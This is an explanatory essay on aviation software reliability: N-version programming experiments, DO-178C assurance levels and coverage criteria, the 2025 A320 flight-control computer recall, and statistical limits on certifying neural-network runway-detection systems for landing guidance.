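Hardware designers make failures rarer by combining independent parts. *N-version programming* tries to do the same for software. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each of three versions is wrong on one run in a million, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together on about three runs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at one run per second, the system would have a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If independence cannot be assumed, the same figures show only that the hourly probability is between zero and about 1 in 100.

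In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor, based on simulated radar echoes and a set of geometric conditions. The students worked alone from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed its own set of 200 random test cases.

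Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 127 inputs on which more than one version failed. There were 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

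Voting still helped. A single version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 and a group of three on about 4 in 100,000, an improvement of roughly 17 times. If the versions' errors had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600 times.

Some of the shared errors came from the same misunderstanding. The program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Other joint failures came from errors that looked unrelated. Every shared error that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved students from both universities, so shared teaching alone does not explain them.

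Littlewood and Strigini explain why programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. Suppose one input in 1,000 is so tricky that half of all programmers get it wrong, while all of them handle the rest correctly. Any one program then fails on 1 input in 2,000. Two programs fail together on 1 input in 4,000, whereas they would do so on only 1 in 4 million if their failures were independent. A failure in one program suggests that the input is hard, which makes a failure in the other much more likely.

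Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, strongly criticized the experiment, as did three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied casual classroom programming, that the problem was too small and the programs were tested too little, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA study in which programmers working in six languages produced very few identical faults.

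In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson argued that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that students had written the UCLA programs too. They also argued that the six-language study counted only identical faults, although different faults can make versions fail on the same input and so defeat a voting system. Its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in such detail that the versions had little room to differ. A NASA project at four universities, in which one of the critics took part, studied 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

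Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence, because they and the NASA group tested it statistically and the UCLA study did not. Their critics had a stronger point about what should count as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted any input on which most versions were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed. In some systems, a disagreement is harmless as long as the computers detect it. The Airbus A310 had two different programs controlling its slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. If the programs' outputs differed too much, the system disconnected, and the pilots could land safely using backup procedures. Such a system is in danger only when both programs make similar mistakes. An aircraft that needs a correct answer at every moment can't rely on disconnecting the system.

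Butler and Finelli add that experiments like these can show that versions don't fail independently, but can never establish independence at the level aircraft need. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and calculate a joint failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a thousandth of the true rate.

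Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should rely on the method for ultra-high reliability, but not that designers should abandon it. The method has since become cheaper. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats their experiment with versions written by AI coding agents, using different models and programming languages. Groups of three versions were again more reliable on average than single versions.

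### Levels instead of probabilities

Regulators therefore ask manufacturers to develop and check software more rigorously the more harm its errors could do, rather than asking for a measured failure rate for those errors. The severity class of the failure condition determines a *development assurance level*, from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect, and that level determines what development and checking work is required.

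For software, DO-178C (2011) sets out that work. The American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote the standard jointly, and the FAA and EASA both accept it. It lists objectives that a developer must meet, such as tracing each piece of code back to a requirement, reviewing the design, and testing the program against every requirement. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

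| Level | Severity class | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement and decision, and every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

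The number of objectives increases most between levels D and C. At level D, developers mostly show that the program does what its top-level requirements say. From level C upwards, they also have to check its detailed design and code. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independent checks for 12 more objectives than level B does.

The last column concerns *structural coverage*, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. Take a program that raises the spoilers if the wheels are on the ground and either the wheels are spinning fast or the pilot has selected reverse thrust. To exercise every statement, one test in which the spoilers go up may be enough. To exercise every decision, the developer also needs a test in which they stay down. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, a criterion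 called *modified condition/decision coverage*. Four tests can do this:

| Test | On the ground | Wheels spinning fast | Reverse thrust selected | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Spoilers up |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Spoilers down |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Spoilers down |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Spoilers up |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the first condition, tests 1 and 3 only in the second, and tests 3 and 4 only in the third. Suppose the programmer wrote "and" instead of "or", so the spoilers need both fast wheels and reverse thrust. A developer who ran one test with all three conditions true and one with all three false would satisfy the criterion for level B but miss the mistake, which tests 1 and 4 would each reveal.

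Tests that cover all the code can still miss an omission, as the anti-missile programs illustrate. A student who forgot the 180-degree case had written no code for it, so tests could run every line of the program without exposing the error. Only a test derived from the requirement, with that case in mind, would find it. If the requirement itself is wrong, a program that meets all 71 objectives may still implement the mistake.

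Complex electronics have a similar standard, DO-254, with the same five levels. Engineers still calculate how often a chip will fail physically, but they use the assurance level to decide how rigorously to guard against errors in its design.

A development assurance level is not a failure rate. Level A software has not been shown to fail less often than once in a billion hours, and nobody has measured how much less often it fails than level B software. Littlewood and Strigini note that the quoted limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failure conditions excludes software faults. A calculated result of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a computer-controlled system therefore covers the pumps, wires and chips, but not mistakes in the program. According to workshop slides by Strigini (2025), Littlewood was asking in the 1980s how the 10⁻⁹ requirement for electronic flight controls had become a claimed fact in Airbus's sales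 talk.

The committee behind earlier editions of the software standard looked for a way to set numerical limits on software errors and gave up. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the current text, which offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that regulators require a very low failure probability but, since nobody can prove that the software meets this requirement, certify it by "some other, insufficient method".

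Some engineers have replied that regulators are right not to ask for a number that nobody can demonstrate, and that demanding one invites self-deception. This is a fair defence of leaving out the number, but it doesn't show that 71 objectives are enough or that they are the right ones. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini answered that even people arguing over which practices work better are arguing over which would lead to fewer accidents, so they cannot avoid probability. They found the same gap in IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, whose users still disagreed about what following its recommended practices proves about a system's reliability.

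In draft guidance from 1991, British nuclear regulators instead told plant designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A designer who needed a lower figure had to add a separate safety system. Such a cap is easier to justify with evidence. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, notes that testing can put an upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures, though not one low enough for systems like avionics. A flight-control program runs many times a second for the whole flight, so with a cap of one failure in 10,000 flights, other safeguards would have to provide almost all the protection.

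### Lower levels for independent parts

Aircraft designers can also share the burden between parts. ARP4754, a guideline from the engineering society SAE for developing whole aircraft and systems, explains how to assign levels when no single part can cause the failure condition by itself. If an error in one part would be enough for a catastrophe, that part needs level A. If two independent parts would both have to go wrong, the manufacturer has two options:

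- develop one part to level A and the other to at least level C
- develop both to level B.

For a hazardous condition, one part must be at level B and the other at least at level D, or both must be at level C. A part may still need a higher level because of another condition it can cause. For example, a landing-gear computer might have a backup for lowering the gear but no backup to stop it from retracting the gear on the runway.

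Suppose that landing with no wheels would be catastrophic, and that one computer controls the normal extension system and another controls the backup. Under the first option, the manufacturer puts most of its effort into one of the computers, which suits a design with one complicated system and one simple one. Under the second option, both programs are at level B. Together they have 138 objectives, compared with 71 for one program at level A, so this option saves effort mainly when the design needs two parts anyway. It often does, because no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic.

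The manufacturer has to justify the independence. Separate teams can make the same mistake if both work from the same faulty requirement, so ARP4754 also considers whether the parts have different requirements and perform different functions. For example, releasing the locks and letting the gear fall is a different task from controlling hydraulic pressure, so a misunderstanding about pressure would not affect it. The anti-missile experiment shows why different functions matter, because its programmers worked separately but all solved the same problem.

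Nobody has measured whether two level B parts are as safe as one level A part. Two level B programs that shared half their dangerous errors would offer much less protection than two that shared one in a thousand, and ARP4754 gives engineers no way to tell which pair they have. Accepting two level B parts in place of one level A part rests on a judgement that independence and rigour can partly replace each other. That judgement is plausible, and the 17-fold improvement from voting supports it, but that figure comes from programs of a few hundred lines.

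### Downer's argument about slow change

If neither tests nor assurance levels can establish a failure rate near 10⁻⁹, something else must explain why airliners are safe. The sociologist John Downer offers an explanation in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He accepts that decades of accident statistics show modern airliners to be extraordinarily reliable, but he denies that certification could have demonstrated this before they flew. Engineers have to decide which conditions to reproduce in tests and which to leave out of models, and some of those decisions will be wrong in ways nobody can foresee.

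In Downer's account, the reliability comes from experience. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so most of a new airliner closely resembles aircraft that have already flown for many millions of hours. Investigators study each accident, and manufacturers correct the faults they find across the fleet. Regulators can then trust a new design largely because it differs little from proven ones. Other industries therefore cannot get the same reliability by copying aviation's paperwork. Downer's main contrast is with nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied in design to build up a comparable record.

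The 3/T bound shows how much flight experience Downer's argument needs. Supporting a rate below 10⁻⁹ takes three billion failure-free hours, which the world's airliners would accumulate in 40 years if together they flew 75 million hours a year. A feature would have to be common to all of them and stay unchanged throughout. The record of a single type flying a few million hours a year can support a claim of around 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸. Downer's argument therefore depends on designs changing slowly, because a record counts only for designs still in use.

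Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 1993 that step-by-step improvement can build justified trust in simple mechanical products, but that trust is harder to justify for software. An engineer can usually predict the effect of thickening a bracket. A small change to a program's text isn't necessarily a small change to its design, because changing one line may alter the behaviour of a distant part of the program. In some large systems, corrections eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. A long record for one version of a program is therefore weaker evidence about the next version than it would be for a bracket.

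The Airbus A320 also counts against the strongest form of the argument. It entered service in 1988 as the first airliner with digital *fly-by-wire* controls, in which computers translate the pilots' commands into movements of the control surfaces. This was a large change that added functions older controls lacked, such as some protection against pilot error. Yet fly-by-wire airliners have been about as safe as others, or safer. Someone defending Downer could answer that military aircraft had flown with electronic controls for years, and that Airbus kept some mechanical backup. But if a change this large still counts as slow, it is hard to say which changes would not.

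The safety record also cannot show how much slow change and careful development each contributed, just as it cannot isolate the effect of the numerical limits. An industry that changed its designs slowly but wrote its software carelessly might have done much worse. Downer's explanation is more convincing as a justification for believing in the low accident rate than as a complete account of what produced it. To justify that belief, he needs only Butler and Finelli's earlier point that no feasible test could have established the rate in advance.

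### The Airbus A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* reports that the descent lasted several seconds. The autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft lost little altitude, but according to news reports, it diverted to Tampa and at least 15 people went to hospital.

Airbus traced the event to a possible malfunction of an elevator aileron computer, one of the fly-by-wire computers that control pitch and roll. It announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls and asked airlines to modify around 6,000 aircraft immediately (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*). EASA issued an emergency order, *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), on 28 November, and the FAA sent American operators its own, dated the same day, according to its later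 rule (FAA, 2026).

From 29 November, EASA's order grounded aircraft with the L104 version of the computer until mechanics had replaced or modified the computer to restore the earlier version, L103+. The only exception was for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The order's current version, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), makes a weaker claim about the cause than Airbus did, calling the computer a "possible contributing factor" and not mentioning radiation. But it describes the worst case as an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure.

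If Airbus's explanation is right, the event combined a random failure with a design failure, which engineers normally treat separately. A particle changing a bit in a computer's memory is a random event, and engineers can estimate how often it happens. The computer's response to the changed bit depends on its design, which is the same in every copy. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that the fix on newer aircraft was to load software that essentially reversed a recent update, and that this took a few hours at most. This suggests that the update had made the computer more vulnerable. Some older aircraft needed new hardware.

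An error that could break up an aircraft calls for level A, or for a combination of independent parts that ARP4754 treats as equivalent. The weakness passed through that process into thousands of aircraft. No realistic amount of testing would have been sure to find it by chance either. If it caused a pitch-down once in ten million flight hours, one computer running continuously on a test bench would take about 1,100 years to show it, while a fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would experience it nearly twice a year.

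The case supports Downer in that service experience revealed a fault that development had missed, and the remedy was to return to a version with a longer record. It also shows the difficulty with software, because the change was an update to a computer on an aircraft family that had been flying for 37 years. The fleet's size helped expose the fault, but it would not be enough to prove a replacement safe. At 18 million hours a year without a failure, it would take 167 years to support a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

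EASA's directive gives no probability that the failure would recur. The agency acted after a single event because of what the same fault could do in the worst case. Since July 2026, it has allowed airlines to install later Airbus-approved versions of the computer. Each version will enter service with no flight record of its own.

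## Setting and testing a failure requirement for a machine-learning component

Reviewers can check each line of conventional software against the requirement it was written to meet, but they cannot do this for a *neural network*, a program that turns an input such as an image into an answer through millions of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called *weights*, come from training, in which a computer adjusts them until the answers match the correct ones on a large set of examples. No single weight corresponds to a requirement. Structural coverage doesn't help much either, because processing a single image runs practically every line of the program. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), developers often fall back on testing the network with *held-out data*, examples they kept out of training. The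 evidence is therefore mostly statistical, and engineers need a number to compare it with.

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses neural networks to locate the runway in camera images during an approach. The Swiss company Daedalean built and flew it in a joint project with the FAA. A camera under the wing takes six images a second. One network finds the runway, and the system cuts out a small square around it. A second network reduces the square to six numbers that describe the runway's outline. Ordinary software combines these with the runway's width, from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position. A filter then blends each new position with earlier ones. Daedalean designed the system for daylight, visibility of at least 4 km and distances between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles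 from the runway.

### From the aircraft down to the network

Engineers first work out how a wrong position would affect the aircraft, which depends on who or what acts on that position. Balduzzi and colleagues assessed the same system for advising a pilot and, only as an example, for steering the landing.

| What goes wrong | System advises the pilot | System steers the landing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, and the loss detected | Minor | Minor |
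| Guidance lost, undetected | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, and the error detected | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong, undetected | Major | Catastrophic |
| Development assurance level of the guidance function | C | A |

Wrong advice is classed as major, and no worse, because the pilot can see the runway and correct the path. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots and MCAS, although here the pilot can check the advice by looking out of the windscreen. The assumption holds only in clear daylight. In fog, a pilot who followed wrong advice could hit the ground, just as an autopilot could.

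On an airliner, the limit for undetected wrong guidance is therefore 10⁻⁵ per flight hour if the guidance advises the pilot and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour if it steers the aircraft. The error can arise only on the approach, so under the FAA's convention of treating each flight as one hour, these become limits per approach.

The network has to share this allowance with other causes of wrong guidance. The fault tree by Balduzzi and colleagues also includes a wrong runway width in the database, a crew that selects the wrong runway, and a position the software extrapolated after losing track of the runway. If engineers gave the network half the allowance for advice, its limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁶ per approach. For simplicity, the network gets the whole allowance in the calculations below.

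For steering, the ban on single catastrophic failures means that the network cannot work alone. Suppose an independent check catches 99 of every 100 wrong positions. The network may then produce an undetected wrong position on one approach in ten million before the check:

10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹ per approach

The same network has an allowable failure probability of 10⁻⁵ when it advises and 10⁻⁷ when it steers with a good check.

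The table also shows that a developer should prefer gaps in the guidance to wrong positions, since a detected gap is minor in both uses and an undetected wrong position is not. A developer can set the system to report a runway only when the network's confidence is high, which produces fewer wrong positions but more gaps. Daedalean instead gave priority to avoiding missed runways in its prototype. Balduzzi and colleagues give this, together with a lack of data, as the main reason for the false detections on its test flights.

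### Why accuracy per image is not a failure rate

A single wrong output need not count as a failure, because the filter can tolerate one bad position and an aircraft barely moves off its path in a tenth of a second. Suppose the network handles ten images a second and gets 99% of them right. It then produces 36,000 outputs an hour, of which 360 are wrong. If each wrong output counted as a failure, the network's failure rate would be 360,000 times the limit for even an indicator lamp.

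Suppose instead that the guidance goes wrong only after ten wrong images in a row, or one second of bad data. If the errors were independent, the probability for any given ten images would be:

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

With 36,000 possible starting points, that is about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ per hour, almost three million times lower than the catastrophic limit. If an engineer believed this figure, they could let the network land the aircraft without further testing.

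The figure is not credible, because images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. If glare or fog hides the runway's edge in one, it will probably hide it in the next. Suppose that 1% of images are still wrong overall, but a wrong image is followed by another 90% of the time. A streak of wrong images begins on average once every 1,000 images, or 36 times an hour. The chance that a streak lasts for at least ten images is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so the guidance goes wrong about 14 times an hour. Accuracy per image is the same in both calculations, but the failure rates differ by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶.

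Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the probability of losing the runway during five minutes of tracking if the network misses it on 10% of images. They put this at 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if the system drops a runway after ten misses in a row, and 0.016 if it does so after five. They assumed for simplicity that misses are independent and said that a complete assessment would have to include correlation.

By their own measurements, errors in the network that estimates the runway's outline stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 images at their camera's rate. A streak of ten images lasts only 1.7 seconds, so all of its errors can be related. They did not report the same measurement for the network that finds the runway, but it processes the same scenes from the same camera, so its errors may be correlated too.

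### Counting approaches instead of images

A better definition of failure covers the whole approach. In this example, engineers might count an approach as a failure if the system reports a position more than 10 metres to the side of the true one for at least a second without flagging the error. They would choose the distance and duration by working out how far the aircraft could follow a wrong position and still recover. A hundred bad images in one patch of glare would then count as one failure, and the measured failure rate would have the same unit as the limit.

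The earlier bound of 3/T determines how many approaches must be tested, where T is now the number of approaches without a failure. The table compares two ways of collecting these approaches. A few test aircraft might fly 20 a day. Alternatively, 100 aircraft in normal service could each carry a camera and a computer that records the network's outputs without showing them to anyone. If each aircraft landed ten times a day, they would record 1,000 approaches a day.

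| Severity class | Limit per approach | Failure-free approaches needed | At 20 a day | At 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 150 days | 3 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 41 years | 300 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 4,100 years | 82 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 410,000 years | 8,200 years |

Recording approaches in normal service makes it feasible to test a network against the limit for a major failure condition, which is enough if the network only advises. Small aeroplanes require fewer approaches because their limits are looser. For a single-engined Cessna 182 like the one Daedalean used, the limits are 10⁻⁴ for a major failure condition and 10⁻⁶ for a catastrophic one, which require 30,000 and three million approaches respectively.

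These counts are valid only if the approaches are independent and resemble real use. Repeated approaches to the same runways may not be independent. Suppose one runway in 1,000 has markings or surroundings that always cause the network to fail. A test on 100 randomly chosen runways has a 90% chance of including none of these, however many approaches the aircraft make. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one runway in 1,000 causes such failures, testers need about 3,000 different runways. A manufacturer could avoid this problem by allowing the system only on runways where it has been tested enough, but a runway would need to be reassessed if its markings changed or a new building went up beside it.

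Testers also need to know the aircraft's true position. Balduzzi and colleagues compared their system with GPS because they had nothing more precise, and they assigned GPS an uncertainty of 10 metres. That uncertainty is as large as the error in the example, so a test of this kind would need better position data. Retraining the network after a failure restarts the count, just as correcting a program does.

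### What statistical bounds guarantee

Researchers have tried to get more out of a limited set of images. *Generalisation* is how well a network's performance on known examples carries over to new ones, and a *generalisation bound* is an upper limit on the difference. EASA and Daedalean examined such bounds in a joint study published in March 2020, using landing guidance as the example.

Some bounds use the complexity of the network and its training data. These need no separate test, but for large networks they are usually too weak to be useful. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a bound that guaranteed an accuracy of a little over 5% for a network that recognises objects in photographs. The network's measured accuracy was 65%.

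Other bounds use test images alone. If the errors follow a normal distribution with spread σ, and a tester measures their average on n independent images, then the true average differs from the measured one by at most:

gap = 5.7 × σ ÷ √n

With the factor of 5.7, the chance that the test images were misleading is about one in 100 million. Balduzzi and colleagues expressed errors as multiples of the network's uncertainty estimate for each image. Assuming a spread of no more than 5 and a million test images, they calculated a gap of 0.029. Collecting the images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and marking the correct answers would take 20 people about six weeks.

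They combined several such bounds so that all of them hold with a probability of at least 1 − 10⁻⁷. Here, 10⁻⁷ is the chance of having drawn an unlucky test set, which is a different quantity from the limit for a hazardous failure, although the numbers look the same. The bounds concern the average and spread of the errors, whereas a crash would come from a rare, very large error.

To estimate the probability of rare errors from the average error, engineers have to assume that errors follow a normal distribution far beyond the range of their data. Under that distribution, an error of more than six standard deviations has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the standard deviation is ten times as large on one image in 10,000, perhaps because of a reflection on the lens, errors beyond the same limit occur on about one image in 18,000. That is almost 30,000 times as often, but the average error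 hardly changes. When Balduzzi and colleagues compared their errors with a normal distribution, the fit was worst at the extremes.

The numbers also depended on favourable assumptions. Daedalean did not have a million test images, so the team assumed that the errors in a million would look like those in a smaller set. The errors on one runway were clearly biased, probably because the network had seen too little training data like it, and the team left that runway out. They explain both choices openly, but a safety assessment has to find runways with unusual errors. Correlation between errors weakens the result further. If errors persist for three seconds, a million images contain only about 55,000 independent ones, and the gap grows from 0.029 to 0.12.

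The same data set looks small when counted in approaches. A light aircraft takes about 90 seconds to fly an approach from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles, so 46 hours contain about 1,850 approaches. If none of them contained a failure, the failure rate would be below about 1.6 × 10⁻³ per approach. That bound is slightly above the limit for a minor failure condition.

If developers train 100 equally good networks, test them all on the same images and keep the one with the best score, that score is partly luck. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the report on EASA's second study with Daedalean, warn that such comparisons will invalidate the guarantee for new images unless developers control them carefully. They also stress that the guarantee applies only if the new images come from the conditions identified during development.

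### Covering the operating conditions

Developers describe those conditions in the *operational design domain*, which states the range of each factor that matters to the network, such as distance, sun angle and runway type. EASA requires developers to define this domain but does not prescribe tools for it, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method. Developers then use the domain to check whether their images include every relevant condition (completeness) and whether conditions appear about as often as in service (representativeness).

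Balduzzi and colleagues measured the completeness of their image data by dividing the range of possible aircraft positions into 1,000 cells. About 700 cells contained at least one image. Most of the empty cells represented situations too dangerous to fly just to collect images, such as a steep approach far to one side of the runway. The team also lacked images of very wide runways, desert surroundings and poor weather, and concluded that its data were not complete enough.

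The 70% figure depends on the size of the cells and on which factors the developers thought of. One large cell would give 100% coverage, and finer cells would give less. The 1,000 cells come from dividing three factors into ten ranges each. Three more factors divided the same way, such as haze, sun angle and runway width, would make a million cells, and a million images would fill them all only if no two fell in the same cell. Even a filled cell is weak evidence, because one good result at a low sun angle does not show that the next will be good.

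Completeness and representativeness can also pull in opposite directions. If a particular kind of glare occurs on one approach in 10,000, a representative set of 1,850 approaches will probably contain none. Testers can collect more of the rare cases deliberately, but then they must weight the results:

failure rate = sum over all conditions of (how often the condition occurs × failure rate in that condition)

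Suppose the network fails on one approach in a million in clear conditions, which make up 99% of approaches, and on one in 1,000 in glare, which makes up the other 1%. The overall failure rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, and glare causes 91% of the failures. A test flown only in clear conditions would miss most of the risk. The manufacturer could exclude glare from the operational design domain, which would cut the failure rate to about 10⁻⁶, but the aircraft would then need a reliable way to recognise glare and another way to land on the 1% of approaches where it occurs.

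Methods for such checks are still immature. EASA managed a two-year research project called Machine Learning Application Approval, and reported in slides on the project that developers often do not address completeness and representativeness and that few tools exist for either.

### Simulated approaches and altered images

Developers can fill the empty cells with computer-generated images, which they can also produce in the quantity needed. A thousand computers simulating 90-second approaches at ten times normal speed would finish 30 million of them in about three days. But if one real approach in 100,000 contains something that the simulator never draws, such as an insect on the lens, and the network always fails when it appears, the true failure rate is at least 10⁻⁵ per approach, whatever the simulated results. To support a limit of 10⁻⁷, the developers would have to know that such omissions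 cause failures on fewer than one approach in ten million, which they can learn only from real flights.

Balduzzi and colleagues also ran a simulation that needs no images. They generated a straight and a curved approach, calculated the correct outline of the runway at each moment, and added random errors of the size that their bounds allowed. They then ran the position calculation and the filter 20 times for each approach. The curved approach produced very large errors in altitude and sideways position before filtering, but no large errors remained afterward. This is useful evidence about the filter but not about the network, because the simulation contains only the errors that the engineers put into it. They also drew the errors independently at each moment, which makes the filter's task easier than it would be in flight.

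Most randomly simulated approaches are uneventful. It is more efficient to search for failures by changing the conditions step by step towards those in which the network does worse. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes this technique as an important part of the safety case for ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems. The search can find rare failures in simulation much sooner than random sampling, but it also misses failures caused by anything the simulation leaves out.

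In a *robustness test*, developers alter real images and see how much the network's answer changes. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred either the runway or the background on approaches to three airfields. In almost all cases, blurring the runway increased the error far more than blurring the background, which suggests that the network was using the right part of the image. On the approach to Buochs in Switzerland, however, the network's answer depended less on the runway's corners and more on their surroundings as the aircraft came closer. A network that relies on the surroundings could make errors after snowfall or building work, even if the runway has not changed. The team did not test how the network responds to small disturbances such as camera noise, though it said a full process would include such tests.

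Tests like these can reveal a weakness and help developers correct it. They do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often anything equivalent to a blurred square of a given size occurs in flight.

### Proofs about neural networks

Testing always leaves some inputs untried. *Formal verification*, a mathematical proof method that programmers sometimes use for conventional software, can cover every input in a stated range. Its best-known use in aviation is on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft.

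ACAS X chooses its advice from precalculated data that are too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers. As *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* explains, researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the data in less memory. The compression is not exact, so a network's advice may sometimes differ from the advice based on the original data.

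In 2017 a group at Stanford University checked 45 such networks for ACAS Xu with a program called Reluplex. Each network received five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and contained 300 simple units. A unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we know which units are positive, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of positive and negative, too many to check one by one, so Reluplex ruled out large groups of them at once. It proved, for instance, that one network always advised a strong right turn if an intruder was near and approaching from the left. It also found inputs that violated other desired properties.

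Such proofs have two limits that matter for the landing network. One is size, because this network takes 128 by 128 pixels as input, which is more than 16,000 numbers instead of five, and the network itself is much larger.

The other problem is stating the property to prove. Engineers can define "near and approaching from the left" with a few inequalities, but nobody can write a formula that separates all the pixel patterns showing a runway from those that don't. Engineers can instead try to prove that small changes to one particular image, such as brightening any of its pixels by up to 1%, never move the estimated runway corner by more than two pixels. Such a proof covers only images very close to that one, so it doesn't cover a patch of fog, which changes thousands of pixels by much more.

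Recent work has not removed these limits. Valentin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal methods often need strong assumptions and scale poorly to complex problems with many inputs. In 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* still described a full explanation of a modern network's decisions as out of reach. It proposes examining the intermediate features that a landing network computes from an image, which might show that the network is using the wrong features to locate the runway. This could strengthen the case for a network, but it does not produce a failure probability.

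Designers of collision-avoidance systems can also combine the network with additional stored data that guarantee the correct advice, a design known as Safety Net. This works because the original data define the right answer for every stored case. No such reference exists for a camera image of an unfamiliar runway.

### How far landing experiments are from the limits

Much of the recent research on vision-based landing uses LARD, a public collection of mostly computer-generated images of runways as seen from approaching aircraft. *LARD 2.0* (2026) improves the data and adds a benchmark for comparing systems. Researchers who use such collections usually report the error for each image, either in pixels or by how much the predicted runway overlaps the true one. These measures have the weakness already described.

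Valentin and colleagues trained a network on LARD that estimates the position of each runway corner and the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainties were often smaller than one pixel and matched the actual errors well, meaning that the network was off by more than a given amount about as often as it predicted. A few thousand images are enough to establish this for errors that occur on one image in 20, but not for errors that occur on one in ten million. The researchers also warn that a network can be very confident and badly wrong on images unlike those it was trained on.

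*Conformal prediction* uses measured errors to set a margin, without assuming the shape of their distribution. Developers take images that they did not use for training and measure how much they must enlarge each predicted box for it to contain the whole runway. If a margin of 12 pixels was enough for 95% of these images, it will be enough for about 95% of new images from the same conditions. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) tests several such margins on different runway detectors. The guarantee is sound, but with n images the lowest error rate it can support is 1 ÷ (n + 1). A rate of 10⁻⁵ would require about 100,000 independent images, and it would still be a rate per image.

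Flight tests measure whole approaches. On 31 March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated its prototype to the FAA on two flights in Florida. Balduzzi and colleagues count eighteen approaches in their summary, although their appendix plots twenty. Some approaches were to runways new to the network, and on others the pilot deliberately flew sharp turns or approached into the sun. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude in the summary that the system "performed well and failure cases were well understood".

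The detailed results are more mixed. During sharp turns the system lost the runway for a few seconds, because its computer could search the full image only every 1.4 seconds. On two approaches it could not identify which of several parallel runways was the right one, detected that its position estimate was too uncertain, and gave no guidance. Between airports it briefly misidentified a river with two bridges as a runway. A wrong runway width in the database caused errors in its height and distance estimates. At dusk, which was outside its intended conditions, it did not detect a runway that the FAA's pilots could see.

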